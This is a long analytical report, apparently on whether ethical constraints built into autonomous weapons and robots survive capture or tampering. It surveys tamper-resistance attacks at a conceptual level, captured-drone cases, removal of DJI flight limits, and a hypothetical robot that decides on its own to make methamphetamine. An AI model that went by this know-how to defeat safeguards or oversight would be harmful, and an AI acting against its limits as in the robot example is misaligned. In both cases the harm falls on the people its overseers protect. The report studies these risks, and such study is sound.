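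They are no more hopeful that technical measures would stop a dishonest manufacturer, and they compare the risk to Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal. They expect the fear of being found out to deter most companies, with ethical standards helping somewhat. That fear would restrain an arms manufacturer less if its customer had asked for the change. The customer is usually a government, which also makes its country's laws, so a law against removing a weapon's ethical constraint would have to bind the state that owns the weapon.

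Winfield has become more pessimistic. In 2016 he thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. The version of the paper published in 2018 says that even with strong governance, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote of his earlier view, "Now I'm not so sure." In 2025 he gave a talk on why we "probably shouldn't" build ethical robots. Both versions of the paper mention military robots only in passing, so applying these doubts to weapons requires further argument.

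### How far the result carries

The experiment greatly simplified ethical decision-making. The blue robot did not have to work out which button was correct. It also did not have to find the red robot, because four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both robots' helmets. The red robot always did what the blue one suggested, whereas a real person who had lost money twice on Walter's advice would probably stop listening. These simplifications make the aggressive robot look more effective than it would be against people, but they have little to do with how easy it was to create.

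Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and in constrained laboratory settings. A fielded weapon would run far more code, and its ethical safeguards might not depend on one number, though they could. Arkin's design, for example, has many rules and several stages but ends in a single true-or-false value that determines whether the weapon may fire.

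The blue robot's values were also written explicitly in a formula that a person could read and edit. A constraint learned from examples has no such line where someone could insert a minus sign, but that doesn't make it permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people can undo the safeguards of openly released AI models by training them further, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats resistance to such tampering as a research goal.

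The most important limitation is that Vanderelst and Winfield were altering their own program. They had the source code, knew which line mattered, and were free to run the new version. Someone who captures a weapon would normally find compiled code, which processors can run but people struggle to read, and one of the blog's readers doubted that the ethics would be so easy to hack in that form. A desktop computer controlled both robots over WiFi, so even someone who stole the blue robot might not have obtained the crucial line.

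Reversing a robot's ethics involves getting access to the software, finding the part that governs ethical behavior, changing it, and making the robot run the altered version. The experiment shows that the change itself can take almost no effort, but it did not measure how much effort the other steps take. If a weapon's ethical constraint is as compact as the blue robot's, designers have to protect it by making those other steps hard.

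## Why does physical possession usually defeat a computer's defences?

Anyone who wants to remove a captured weapon's ethical safeguards has to find the relevant software and make the weapon run an altered version. Security engineers have spent decades trying to prevent this kind of tampering by people who have the device in their hands, mostly to protect bank PINs and television subscriptions. Their record is the best available guide to how well a weapon would resist it.

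### Where the rule comes from

The best-known version of the rule is the third of Microsoft's immutable laws, which Scott Culp wrote for the company in 2000. Microsoft's security team investigated thousands of reports a year, and some described problems that no patch could fix because, in Microsoft's words, "they result from the way computers work". Culp's examples of what an intruder could do with a computer in hand included smashing it with a sledgehammer, replacing its chips, and copying its disk and guessing the password at leisure.

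Critics called the law an excuse for not fixing things. Johansson (2008), in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, recalled that it was used in several cases to dismiss vulnerability reports. He also considered whether the law still held given full-disk encryption, which had become practical since 2000, and answered with "a firm probably". He thought it was the most doubtful of the three laws he reviewed.

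*Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) had already put the point more carefully, arguing that what matters most is whether an opponent can get *unsupervised* access. A bank keeps the machine that checks PINs in a watched computer room and controls engineers' visits, so fairly simple protection may do. A satellite television company sends its decoder cards to customers' homes, where nobody is watching. After reading a draft of the paper, a senior official at a government agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that designers can at most "impose cost and delay". That is more useful than Microsoft's law because it raises the question of how much cost and delay designers can impose.

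### Why the holder has the advantage

An autonomous weapon has to work when the enemy jams its radio, so it carries its program, its rules and any keys it needs to decrypt them. Microsoft compares a key hidden on a computer to a house key under the doormat. The computer's own software must be able to find the key, so a determined enough intruder can find it too.

Devices that sometimes go online are easier to protect, because a remote server can hold some of their secrets and detect odd behaviour. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, contrasts them with satellite television cards, which had to check whether to unlock a channel without a server's help and so needed much stronger protection. An autonomous weapon out of contact with its base also has no server to rely on, so it needs the same kind of protection as the cards.

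The holder also has time. A laboratory can work on a captured weapon for months and fail repeatedly, whereas a burglar in a computer room has minutes. Anderson and Kuhn describe a technique that a Cambridge team used to reconstruct a chip's layout. It took two weeks on the Intel 80386, a personal computer processor, and the team usually needed about six copies of a chip to get the result right. An army with only one captured weapon therefore has to be more careful than an army with dozens, which can ruin a few.

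During that time the holder controls everything around the computer. They can choose its power supply, temperature and inputs, observe its outputs, and replace any part.

Attack methods also improve while the chip stays the same. In 2001 Anderson advised a manufacturer on a chip and helped build in countermeasures to every attack he and his colleagues knew about. By 2009 one of those colleagues, Sergei Skorobogatov, was reading its keys by a method the designers had not anticipated. Weapons can stay in service for decades, which gives attackers time to develop new attacks.

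### The main kinds of attack

Some attacks read the device's storage. Reading changes nothing by itself, but it can reveal keys and show where the constraint is.

Other attacks replace the software, and these are the main danger to an ethical constraint. If a computer can't resist physical tampering, Anderson writes, "an attacker can simply change the software".

Someone who holds the computer can also push its chip outside normal operating conditions until it makes an error they can exploit. Anderson and Kuhn warn that corrupting a single instruction can defeat a password or access-rights check. Arkin's governor ultimately produces a single true-or-false value, so a well-timed error there could have as much effect as a rewritten rule, though the attacker would have to cause it again for each shot.

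The least invasive attacks only observe the chip. A processor's power use, timing and emissions vary with what it is calculating, and an attacker can use those variations to work out its keys. When the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to do this in 1998, every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. According to Anderson, the discovery delayed the industry's development by a couple of years.

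### Going around the computer

The holder can also bypass the computer and drive the actuators directly. The motors, steering and weapon release respond to signals, so the holder can disconnect the original computer and send those signals from another one.

Johansson gives an everyday example of the same design mistake. Security guidance for Windows once recommended disabling the shut-down button on the log-on screen so that nobody could turn off a computer without logging on and leaving a record. But anyone close enough to click that button could press the power switch or pull out the cord. A similar setting made people log on before removing a laptop from its docking station, but Johansson points out that a thief would just take the dock too.

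The television industry made a more expensive version of this mistake when it added a second chip to its cards to do the decryption. According to Anderson, this chip always worked out the key for the current programme and passed it to the card's main processor, which decided whether to release it to the decoder. Pirates tapped the connection between the two chips and took the key before it reached the processor, so they never had to defeat the processor's decision.

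Arkin's lethality permitter, the last gate before the actuators, can block only the commands that pass through it. Encryption, signed software and tamper-proof seals don't stop someone who holds the weapon from bypassing the permitter, because they protect a computer that the holder no longer uses. Spreading the constraint through a neural network so that nobody can find it doesn't help either, because the holder can bypass the constraint without finding it.

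Replacing the weapon's computer is the one attack that defeats any constraint on it, however well protected. But the attacker also loses the computer's other functions, such as navigation, target recognition and aiming. Replacing it with a remote control produces a remotely piloted weapon, which can still kill people but no longer selects its own targets. To get an autonomous weapon without ethical constraints, the attacker has to supply their own targeting software.

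How much someone loses by bypassing a weapon's targeting software depends on the weapon. In a small, cheap drone, that software may be the only part worth stealing, so bypassing it gains little. A large armed aircraft's airframe and munitions are valuable whatever controls them, but building a new controller would be a serious engineering project. The state that owns the aircraft can give that project to the manufacturer.

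### What each defence assumes

Three common defences protect the computer itself. Each works only under certain conditions.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Makes a removed disk or memory chip unreadable | The holder can't get the key from the device or from a person |
| Start-up checks | Block any software without the maker's digital signature | The checking code has no exploitable flaw, the holder can't replace the part that runs it, and the maker's signing key stays secret |
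| Protected key storage | Keeps keys inside a separate chip that uses them without releasing them | The chip resists reading, and the holder can't misuse it through the rest of the computer |

Encrypted storage works best when the device is off and the key is somewhere else. Johansson explains that BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, by default keeps the key in a chip inside the computer so that the computer can start unattended. A well-funded attacker can then start the computer and attack it while it runs. Requiring a separate device to unlock the disk is safer because the attacker has to get that device too. A drone's crew could likewise load a key before take-off, but the drone would have to carry the key in flight and might come down with the power still on.

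Start-up checks suit an ethical constraint better than protections that only stop people reading the software, because they guard against alteration. The maker signs each approved version with a secret key. The weapon stores only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Someone could therefore read all the data in the weapon and still be unable to sign an altered program.

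They would have to find a flaw instead, and even specialised security hardware has flaws. Anderson describes how Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found one in 2019 in a hardware security module, a device built to guard cryptographic keys. The flaw let them permanently load any software they liked and extract all the secrets inside. Anderson also suggests that people who want to run their own version of Linux on a computer with a start-up chip may not have to break the chip if they can ignore it.

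The maker's signature also gives no protection against the maker, or against a government that can order the maker to sign something.

Protected key storage has a similar weakness when it relies on less secure parts. Some hardware wallets for cryptocurrency have combined a secure chip with a less secure one that drives the display. A hotel maid left alone with such a wallet for a few minutes could replace the display chip's software, and the secure chip could not detect the change. A weapon's constraint could likewise run on a secure chip but depend on cameras and recognition software outside it. If the weapon's holder alters these to report an empty field, the constraint will allow the attack.

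Tamper sensors set off an alarm or erase the keys when someone opens the case, but making them sensitive enough to miss fewer intrusions also causes more false alarms. Temperature causes the most trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a device that destroys itself when frozen won't reliably survive delivery, and Anderson bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. Military equipment has to tolerate temperatures from −55°C to +155°C. A sensor sensitive enough to catch a careful intruder might also disable the drone it protects after a hard landing.

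Anderson mentions that a computation that doesn't need to be secret can also be protected from alteration by running it on several servers that vote on the result. This helps only if the servers are in different places or under different people's control, but whoever captures a weapon gets all its processors.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government grades cryptographic hardware and software under FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It sets out four levels and takes its technical requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard. The newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps the four levels and notes that the cryptographic techniques are identical at all of them, so a higher level means better protection around the cipher rather than a stronger cipher.

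The middle column below is based on Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography* and the website of SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Level | Physical protection | Use on a captured weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering | Almost none, since the captor doesn't mind leaving marks |
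| 3 | Tamper-resistant hardware with a high probability of detecting and responding to intrusion | Some delay, varying greatly between products |
| 4 | A complete envelope meant to detect and respond to every unauthorised attempt at access | A serious obstacle |

Level 4 is meant for places with no physical security, such as a battlefield. It is much stronger than level 3, which Anderson writes that an attacker can sometimes defeat "with a Swiss army knife". He says a banker buying these devices probably won't know about the gap. From the 1990s to 2019, many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels. He adds that in many fields, including defence, buyers want a certificate more than real protection.

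NIST says that conformance to its standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and that the main goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That goal is realistic for a bank. It is harder to meet for a weapon, because a state at war may put a very high value on learning how its enemy's weapons work and doesn't need to make a profit.

The standard also covers cryptographic modules, which can be small, rather than whole targeting computers. Anderson and Kuhn note that sealing a package limits how much heat it can shed, and that larger packages are more prone to false alarms. Both problems would be worse for a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in live video. Designers would probably put the keys in a level 4 module, perhaps with a small final check, and leave most of the software outside it.

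### "Usually" and "anyone"

The IBM 4758 is the best evidence that physical possession doesn't always defeat a computer's defences. Banks used this security module in the early 2000s, and it was the first commercial product to reach the highest FIPS level. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it but never found a way through the hardware. He says that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack.

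They did, however, get keys and PINs out of the 4758. The banking software that most customers ran on it accepted commands that were each legitimate but could leak secrets when sent in a certain order. The module's certificate covered only the hardware.

The Dallas DS5002FP fared much worse, although a European signals security agency had described its product family as the most secure processors on general sale. Anderson and Kuhn report that Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory in less than three months, using about $300 worth of special equipment.

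Most chips fall between those two, though where they fall has changed over the years. In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he thought an attacker might be delayed by a year and have to spend over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he judged that attackers were catching up again, and expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands. So it is fair to say that physical possession usually defeats the defences of ordinary commercial chips, but that claim would be too strong for the best security modules if they ran flawless software.

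Whether someone holding a device can defeat its defences depends on their skill and resources. In 1991, IBM's engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. An ordinary microcontroller is meant to stop only clever outsiders, while IBM designed the 4758 to stop funded organisations. Kuhn counted as a clever outsider when he broke the Dallas chip, but most people who pick up a crashed drone lack his skill.

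But they may be able to hire someone like him. Anderson considers the IBM scheme dated because outsiders can now rent equipment that only large organisations used to own, some of it for about a hundred dollars an hour. When he wrote, firms in China would reconstruct a chip's circuits for 30 cents per logic gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard. An armed group with money and the right contacts might buy such a service, but a commercial laboratory might refuse to work on a part from a missile.

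Money doesn't guarantee success either. In 2016 the FBI's director said the bureau could not unlock a dead gunman's iPhone without Apple's help. Skorobogatov set out to prove him wrong and had a working attack by August. The FBI had the phone, money and a strong motive, but it apparently lacked the right specialist.

Owners sometimes attack their own devices, and they may have good reasons. Diabetics who can program often want to control their own insulin pumps, but the manufacturers try to stop them. Skorobogatov reverse-engineered one pump because a patients' charity wanted its keys. A drone crew whose weapon keeps aborting sound missions would be in a similar position, and would also have the manuals.

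### What a break costs per weapon

The first break of a design is expensive because the attacker has to learn how it works. After that, the price depends on how much of the work carries over to the next unit. If the first break costs *F*, each unit then costs *r* to alter, and the attacker holds *n* units, the average cost is

*F*/*n* + *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the first weapon's defences costs $500,000 and altering each weapon costs $200. An army that has captured 1,000 identical weapons spends $700 per weapon ($500 + $200), while one that has captured only five spends $100,200 per weapon.

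Designers can change this by giving every unit its own keys, so that the secrets from one don't unlock the others. In the worst case for the attacker, each weapon then costs the full $500,000 to break into. More often, part of the initial spending goes on learning that the attacker can reuse. The middle row below covers the case where $450,000 went on learning and $50,000 of laboratory work must be repeated for each weapon.

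| Design | Total for 1,000 weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All units share the same keys | $700,000 | $700 |
| Separate keys, but the learning carries over | $50.65 million | $50,650 |
| Separate keys, and nothing carries over | $500.2 million | $500,200 |

Many pay-television cards shared one secret key, so breaking one card let pirates make large numbers of counterfeits. Anderson explains that bank cards need only moderate physical protection because a thief who breaks one gets access to just one account.

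Giving each weapon its own key doesn't help if they all share a flaw. Every iPhone has a different key, but the forensics company Cellebrite exploited a bug in the permanent start-up code, which was the same across phones. If a weapon's start-up check has a similar bug, the cost may return to the $700 figure once an attacker finds it.

Someone who controls the actuators directly doesn't need any keys. The replacement controller has to be designed only once, and each further weapon requires only another copy and someone to fit it.

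### When a delay is enough

A defence doesn't have to last for ever if the secret soon loses its value. A radio code that changes every day is safe in a chip that takes a week to break. The US government's secure telephones used the same principle. Each user had a "crypto ignition key", and a thief who stole one needed an actual telephone to impersonate its owner, and could do so only until someone reported the key or the telephone stolen. When pirate television cards appeared, television companies broadcast a command that switched legitimate cards to new keys, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until somebody repeated the attack.

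Delay protects a weapon's mission data better than its ethical constraint. Tomorrow's route and target list are useless in six months, but if an enemy takes a year to remove the constraint, the weapon is still dangerous unless the war has ended, the battery or explosive has deteriorated, or the other side has learned to shoot that model down. The delay can still help, because a front-line unit that captures a drone can't use it without the constraint that week.

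### Has AI made reverse engineering cheaper?

Anderson wrote that attackers reconstructing chips could rent the equipment and buy the software, but that skilled reverse engineers were scarce. AI can now do some of that skilled work, at least on software.

Hobbyists have used AI to rebuild readable source code for commercial video games from the compiled programs. AI can probably also help to locate the ethical rules in a weapon's compiled code, so compiling the code protects those rules less well than it once did.

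Games are unusually well suited to reconstruction by an AI agent, though, because the agent can automatically check its work against the original program. An attacker could use the same check while reconstructing a weapon's software. Once they change the rules, they have no original to compare with and have to test whether the altered weapon still flies and hits its targets.

The hobbyists also started with complete copies of the games. Someone with a captured weapon may first have to extract the program from a protected chip and then get past the signature check. AI may help plan this and find flaws in the checking code, but the laboratory work must still be done by hand, with equipment and spare chips.

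In the cost example, AI would mainly reduce the price of the first break. If it cut that price from $500,000 to $50,000, an army with 1,000 identical weapons would pay $250 for each instead of $700, which would hardly affect its plans. An armed group with five weapons would pay $10,200 for each instead of $100,200, and might now be able to afford it.

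## What has happened to robots and weapons in other hands?

Armies have been taking each other's drones apart for years, and hobbyists do the same with drones they bought in shops. In most known cases, people studied or copied the machine. The clearest examples of people removing a limit the maker had built in involve consumer drones and a civilian pistol.

### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

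The Molniya, or "Lightning", is a cheap Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026, one was heading for a petrol station when it failed to get round a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. Kramer reported in The New York Times that operators had sent the drone to the station, and that it most likely picked out the propane tanks there on its own (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

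Ukraine obtained the wreckage, along with other AI-guided drones that had failed to explode. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the US chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted. They could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of objects its developers had trained it to attack.

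This is a case of reading, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The claims about the code also come from Ukrainian officials, who are at war with the drone's makers. Other details support their account. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals.

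The code matters because the hardware alone proves little. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) explains that a drone without an antenna might simply be flying to stored coordinates, and that a chip on a circuit board shows only that the chip was there. Encryption might have hidden the code. Encryption that stops an enemy from finding a weapon's ethical constraint would also stop investigators from finding out that its developers had trained it to attack propane tanks at petrol stations.

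The case provides very little evidence about how long it would take to break into a protected computer, because the data was unencrypted. The Russian developers may not have thought it worth protecting an experimental drone that they expected to explode.

The same computer has turned up in other Russian weapons. DroneXL counts four families, including a cruise missile and a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) also reports its use in several types of strike weapon. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote in July that Russia was using another of these drones, the V2U, to train its neural network. If the weapons also share software, anything investigators learn from one will make the next easier to examine. Anyone can buy the computer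 from a reseller, though, so a thief who wanted a Molniya's targeting system would mainly be after the trained software.

None of these accounts describes Ukraine flying a recovered Molniya or changing its code. They mention what the drone was looking for and where it was going, but no instruction to spare anything, so it apparently had no ethical constraint to remove.

### Russia and the Hornet

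The Hornet is an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against Russian forces. In December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads design at a Russian drone development centre, told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had opened up its "brain". *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Mironov, 2026), an article on the website of Russia's state broadcaster, reports that they put the software into what Kuzyakin called a cybernetic sleep. In this state the drone flew simulated missions and destroyed imaginary targets until the engineers understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they had also gained access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian army.

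Kuzyakin designs drones for the Russian side, and the reports cite no evidence beyond his word. *Сон разума* (2026) makes the same claim on Life.ru, a site that declares funding from a Russian ministry. The article adds that Kuzyakin regards such studies as part of developing Russia's own highly autonomous drones, and that his engineers are interested in the Americans' mistakes as well as their successes.

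He had been less admiring of the Hornet in October, when, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said that it ran preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, and that talk of "smart AI" on board was a myth. Both statements could be true, since software made of preset algorithms may still be well worth reading. But it suited him to belittle the drone in October and to have cracked something impressive in December.

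If the claim is accurate, this is another case of reading, more advanced than the Molniya case. Testing altered software on real drones uses up the drones, but with a working simulation engineers could try hundreds of versions without losing any. Kuzyakin also credited neural-network algorithms with part of the break-in. That is plausible given what AI can now do with compiled software, though the reports don't explain what the algorithms did.

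He did not claim to have built a copy or sent a captured Hornet back into battle. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) quotes a military commentator, Yuri Knutov, who predicted on the day the news came out that Russia would copy the technology.

### The underwater drone in the Strait of Hormuz

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "trapped" a US uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre autonomous vehicle that the US company Anduril sells for seabed surveys, mine hunting and intelligence gathering. Reuters could not verify the Guards' account (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). However, Iran released a photograph, and Anduril confirmed that it had lost one of its vessels, according to the later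 version of the story in AsiaOne (*Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

The American account is much less dramatic. In *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*, Navy Captain Tim Hawkins, a US Central Command spokesman, told Vincent (2026) that the vehicle had malfunctioned and drifted for more than a day before Iran's announcement. He said it was a defective older model that had gathered no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

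Hawkins had an obvious reason to play down the loss. His statement also leaves out the most important part here, the software that lets a Dive-LD work for days without a crew. A vehicle without classified sonar can still contain a lot of useful code.

Two weeks later, a Guards spokesman said that Iran would begin reverse-engineering the vehicle, according to *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state media. By November, an adviser to the Guards was saying that experts were working on equipment captured during the war, according to Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* collected jokes Iranian embassies made about the capture, including one that promised an "unboxing ceremony by our reverse engineers".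 It also reports that analysts told Reuters the vehicle was unlikely to give Iran a decisive advantage.

Iran has the Dive-LD and says it is studying it, but none of the four outcomes is established. The Guards later claimed to have captured a second vehicle, which they described as a Remus 600 (Press TV, *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Even if the claim is true, the Remus 600 is a different model, so it doesn't give Iran's engineers a spare Dive-LD to practise on.

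Anduril responded to the loss by calling the Dive-LD "attritable", meaning that its designers expect to lose some. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considers the capture significant but also notes that the vehicle was meant for risky waters. Designers who expect losses can leave their best sonar off the vehicle, but they can't leave off an ethical constraint, because it has to be on the weapon to work.

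### Copies of captured drones

Iran made a similar claim in December 2011, when it displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone, in remarkably good condition. It said its forces had taken electronic control of the aircraft and brought it down, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The same disagreement came up over the Dive-LD fifteen years later. A captor gains prestige from a successful hijacking, and an owner would much rather admit to a fault, so neither account is very reliable without outside evidence.

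Iran said that it had extracted data from the RQ-170, and in 2014 it unveiled what it called a copy. Outsiders had reason to be sceptical of a display model. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170. The Israeli account is better evidence, because Israel had the wreckage and no reason to exaggerate the skill of Iranian engineers.

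Iran took years to copy the American aircraft, and the wreckage and photographs mostly establish that the copies share its flying-wing shape. An engineer can reproduce that shape without reading the aircraft's code. Nobody outside Iran has shown that the copies run American software, and if Iran could not read or reproduce the original electronics, it would have needed its own.

The United States has since copied an Iranian weapon in return, the Shahed-136, a cheap drone that flies to a target and explodes. The case is unusually clear because a US official said that the military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. In late 2025, US forces in the Middle East received a similar drone called LUCAS, built by the Arizona company SpektreWorks, and they used it against Iran in 2026.

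Russia got the Shahed by agreement with Iran, which supplied finished drones and then helped Russia make its own. Russian engineers have kept changing the design, and one result is the variant that Ukrainian investigators linked to the Jetson Orin. If Iran had built an ethical constraint into the original, Russia could have left it out at the factory without having to defeat any tamper resistance, and Iran would have had little say. A sale with production rights gives the new owner far more than a captured wreck does, although captured weapons get more attention.

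None of these cases involved reuse, although simpler weapons are often reused after capture. Ukrainian crews were able to drive captured Russian tanks into battle in 2022 because a tank has no software that checks who is driving. A drone that explodes on arrival leaves less to reuse, and an army that already makes thousands of drones has little need for one damaged foreign drone.

### Flight limits on consumer drones

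The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. For years, the drones' software compared their position with a map of restricted zones, such as the areas around airports, and blocked flights there whatever the pilot wanted. In 2017, while Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from consumer drones, DJI extended the restricted zones to parts of Iraq and Syria.

DJI designed the limits mainly for aviation safety, and they involved no moral judgement. But they worked much as a simple constraint on a weapon would, because they ran on the machine itself and overrode the operator's commands.

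After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to rely on DJI drones to spot targets and drop small bombs. People on both sides altered the drones' software so that DJI's flight limits no longer applied. The altered drones still flew and filmed as before, so this is a clear case of removal. It is also the best evidence for the second step of the argument against machine ethics, that whoever holds a machine can usually change it.

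The removal also happened on a large scale, because once somebody had worked out how to alter one model, others could use the same file. Someone who captures a single Dive-LD does not have that advantage.

The comparison with weapons is limited because DJI was selling a consumer product and had no reason to protect a map of airports as carefully as a bank protects its keys. A weapon's designers could make its safeguards much slower to override. But they would also face more determined opponents than the hobbyists DJI had in mind, as DJI did once its customers were at war.

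DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and said it did not want people using its drones in combat, but resellers kept supplying them. Meanwhile, both countries expanded their own drone industries, whose drones have no foreign company's limits to remove.

In January 2025 DJI stopped automatically blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States. Its app now warns pilots and lets them decide, on the principle that the operator is responsible for the flight. DJI made this change for civilian pilots, for reasons unrelated to Ukraine, but anyone who had relied on the block lost it through an official update, without any tampering. The manufacturer of an autonomous weapon could remove an ethical constraint just as easily.

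### A smart gun

The German company Armatix designed its iP1, a small-calibre pistol, to fire only when it was close to a matching electronic watch on the owner's wrist. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed at the DEF CON security conference that someone without the watch could fire the gun.

This lock controlled who could fire the pistol, whereas an ethical constraint controls what a weapon may shoot at. The pistol is closer to the guns that Scholz and Galliott imagine, which would not fire at people when an unauthorised person held them. In both, a device on the weapon controls whether the trigger works, and the weapon is just as deadly if someone defeats that device.

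Plore was an individual working in spare time, without the resources of a state laboratory. The demonstration therefore suggests that even the weakest attackers in the threat model could defeat a product with modest protection. The lock could still be useful to parents who worry about a small child finding a pistol in a drawer. It could stop a child, who has none of Plore's skills, even if it failed against a thief who had read about the demonstration.

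Later designers dropped the watch. In 2023 the American company Biofire announced a pistol that unlocks when it recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. It is hard to tell from the company's own publicity whether that design resists a skilled attacker any better. No army is known to have made such locks standard on its soldiers' guns. Soldiers probably worry more that a gun will fail to fire in an ambush than that a thief will be able to use it.

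In both of these removal cases, the person who defeated the limit started with a working device and did not have to capture it. Drone pilots wanted to fly where DJI had forbidden it, and Plore wanted to test a product. Neither case involved an enemy laboratory, the setting that figures in most discussions of tampering. This fits the suspicion that a weapon's owners are as much a threat to its ethical constraints as their enemies are.

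### What goes unreported

The few public cases are a poor basis for estimating how often tampering succeeds. State laboratories keep their best results secret, because an enemy who learns that its weapon has an exploitable flaw will fix it. Other governments claim successes they may not have had. Governments also rarely announce failed attempts, such as a year of fruitless work on a captured drone.

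Selective reporting can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose engineers try to alter 100 captured weapons and succeed with 30. If they announce 15 of the successes and only 2 of the 70 failures, the public hears of 17 attempts with an 88% success rate. If secrecy cuts the announced successes to 3, the apparent rate drops to 60%. The true rate is 30% in both cases. Such reports, if true, can show that something is possible, but they give almost no idea of how often it happens.

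No public report describes anyone removing an ethical constraint from a captured autonomous weapon and then using the weapon. Few weapons, if any, have had such a constraint, so the lack of reports is not reassuring. It would be meaningful only if armies had fielded many constrained weapons and lost some to enemies with a reason to alter them.

The consumer drones and the pistol provide some of the missing evidence, because each had a real limit that somebody removed. These cases mostly show how ordinary commercial protection holds up when the owner wants to remove it. There is still almost no public evidence about what happens when an enemy gets hold of a well-protected weapon.

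| Case | Who obtained what | Who says so | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya drones, 2026 | Ukraine recovered wreckage and unexploded drones with an unencrypted computer | Ukrainian officials; Nvidia confirmed the hardware | Reading |
| Hornet drone, 2026 | A Russian design centre says it opened the drone's software | The centre's chief designer, through state media | Reading, if true |
| Dive-LD underwater vehicle, 2026 | Iran took a vehicle that the US calls defective | Iran, with the loss confirmed by Anduril | None shown; Iran says it is reverse-engineering it |
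| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | Iran took a largely intact aircraft | Iran; Israeli officers on a later copy | Copying of the airframe; reading claimed |
| Shahed-136 drone, 2025 | The US obtained an Iranian drone | A US official | Copying |
| DJI consumer drones, from 2022 | Users in Russia and Ukraine had drones with built-in flight limits | Widely reported on both sides | Removal of a limit on where drones fly |
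| Armatix iP1 pistol, 2017 | A hacker had a gun with an electronic lock | The hacker, in a public demonstration | Removal of a limit on who can fire |

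## Can the constraint be made inseparable from the machine?

People who removed DJI's flight limits still had a working drone. Some researchers hope to build constraints that are harder to remove. They would put them in the machine's operating system or hardware, prove mathematically that other software can't bypass them, or train them into a neural network so firmly that further training doesn't remove them.

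### Ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that ethical control of robots will be "dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the operating system, the software that a robot's other programs rely on. They imagine that NATO has fitted every military robot with excellent ethical controls, but as ordinary programs running on top of the operating system. In this scenario, a well-funded terrorist group steals a robot, removes those programs and keeps the rest. Car owners similarly use instructions from the internet to disable their speed limiters, and the cars still drive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect people to be far more motivated to remove a military robot's ethical controls than to drive fast.

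Their remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer between the robot's sensors and actuators and its higher-level planning. The robot could do nothing without this layer's approval. Ideally the layer would also vet every change to the software, because a robot can go wrong without any attacker. In their main example, set in 2084, a healthcare company installs an empathy program in a robot that looks after a dying man with a young daughter. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer and decides to provide for the family by making methamphetamine.

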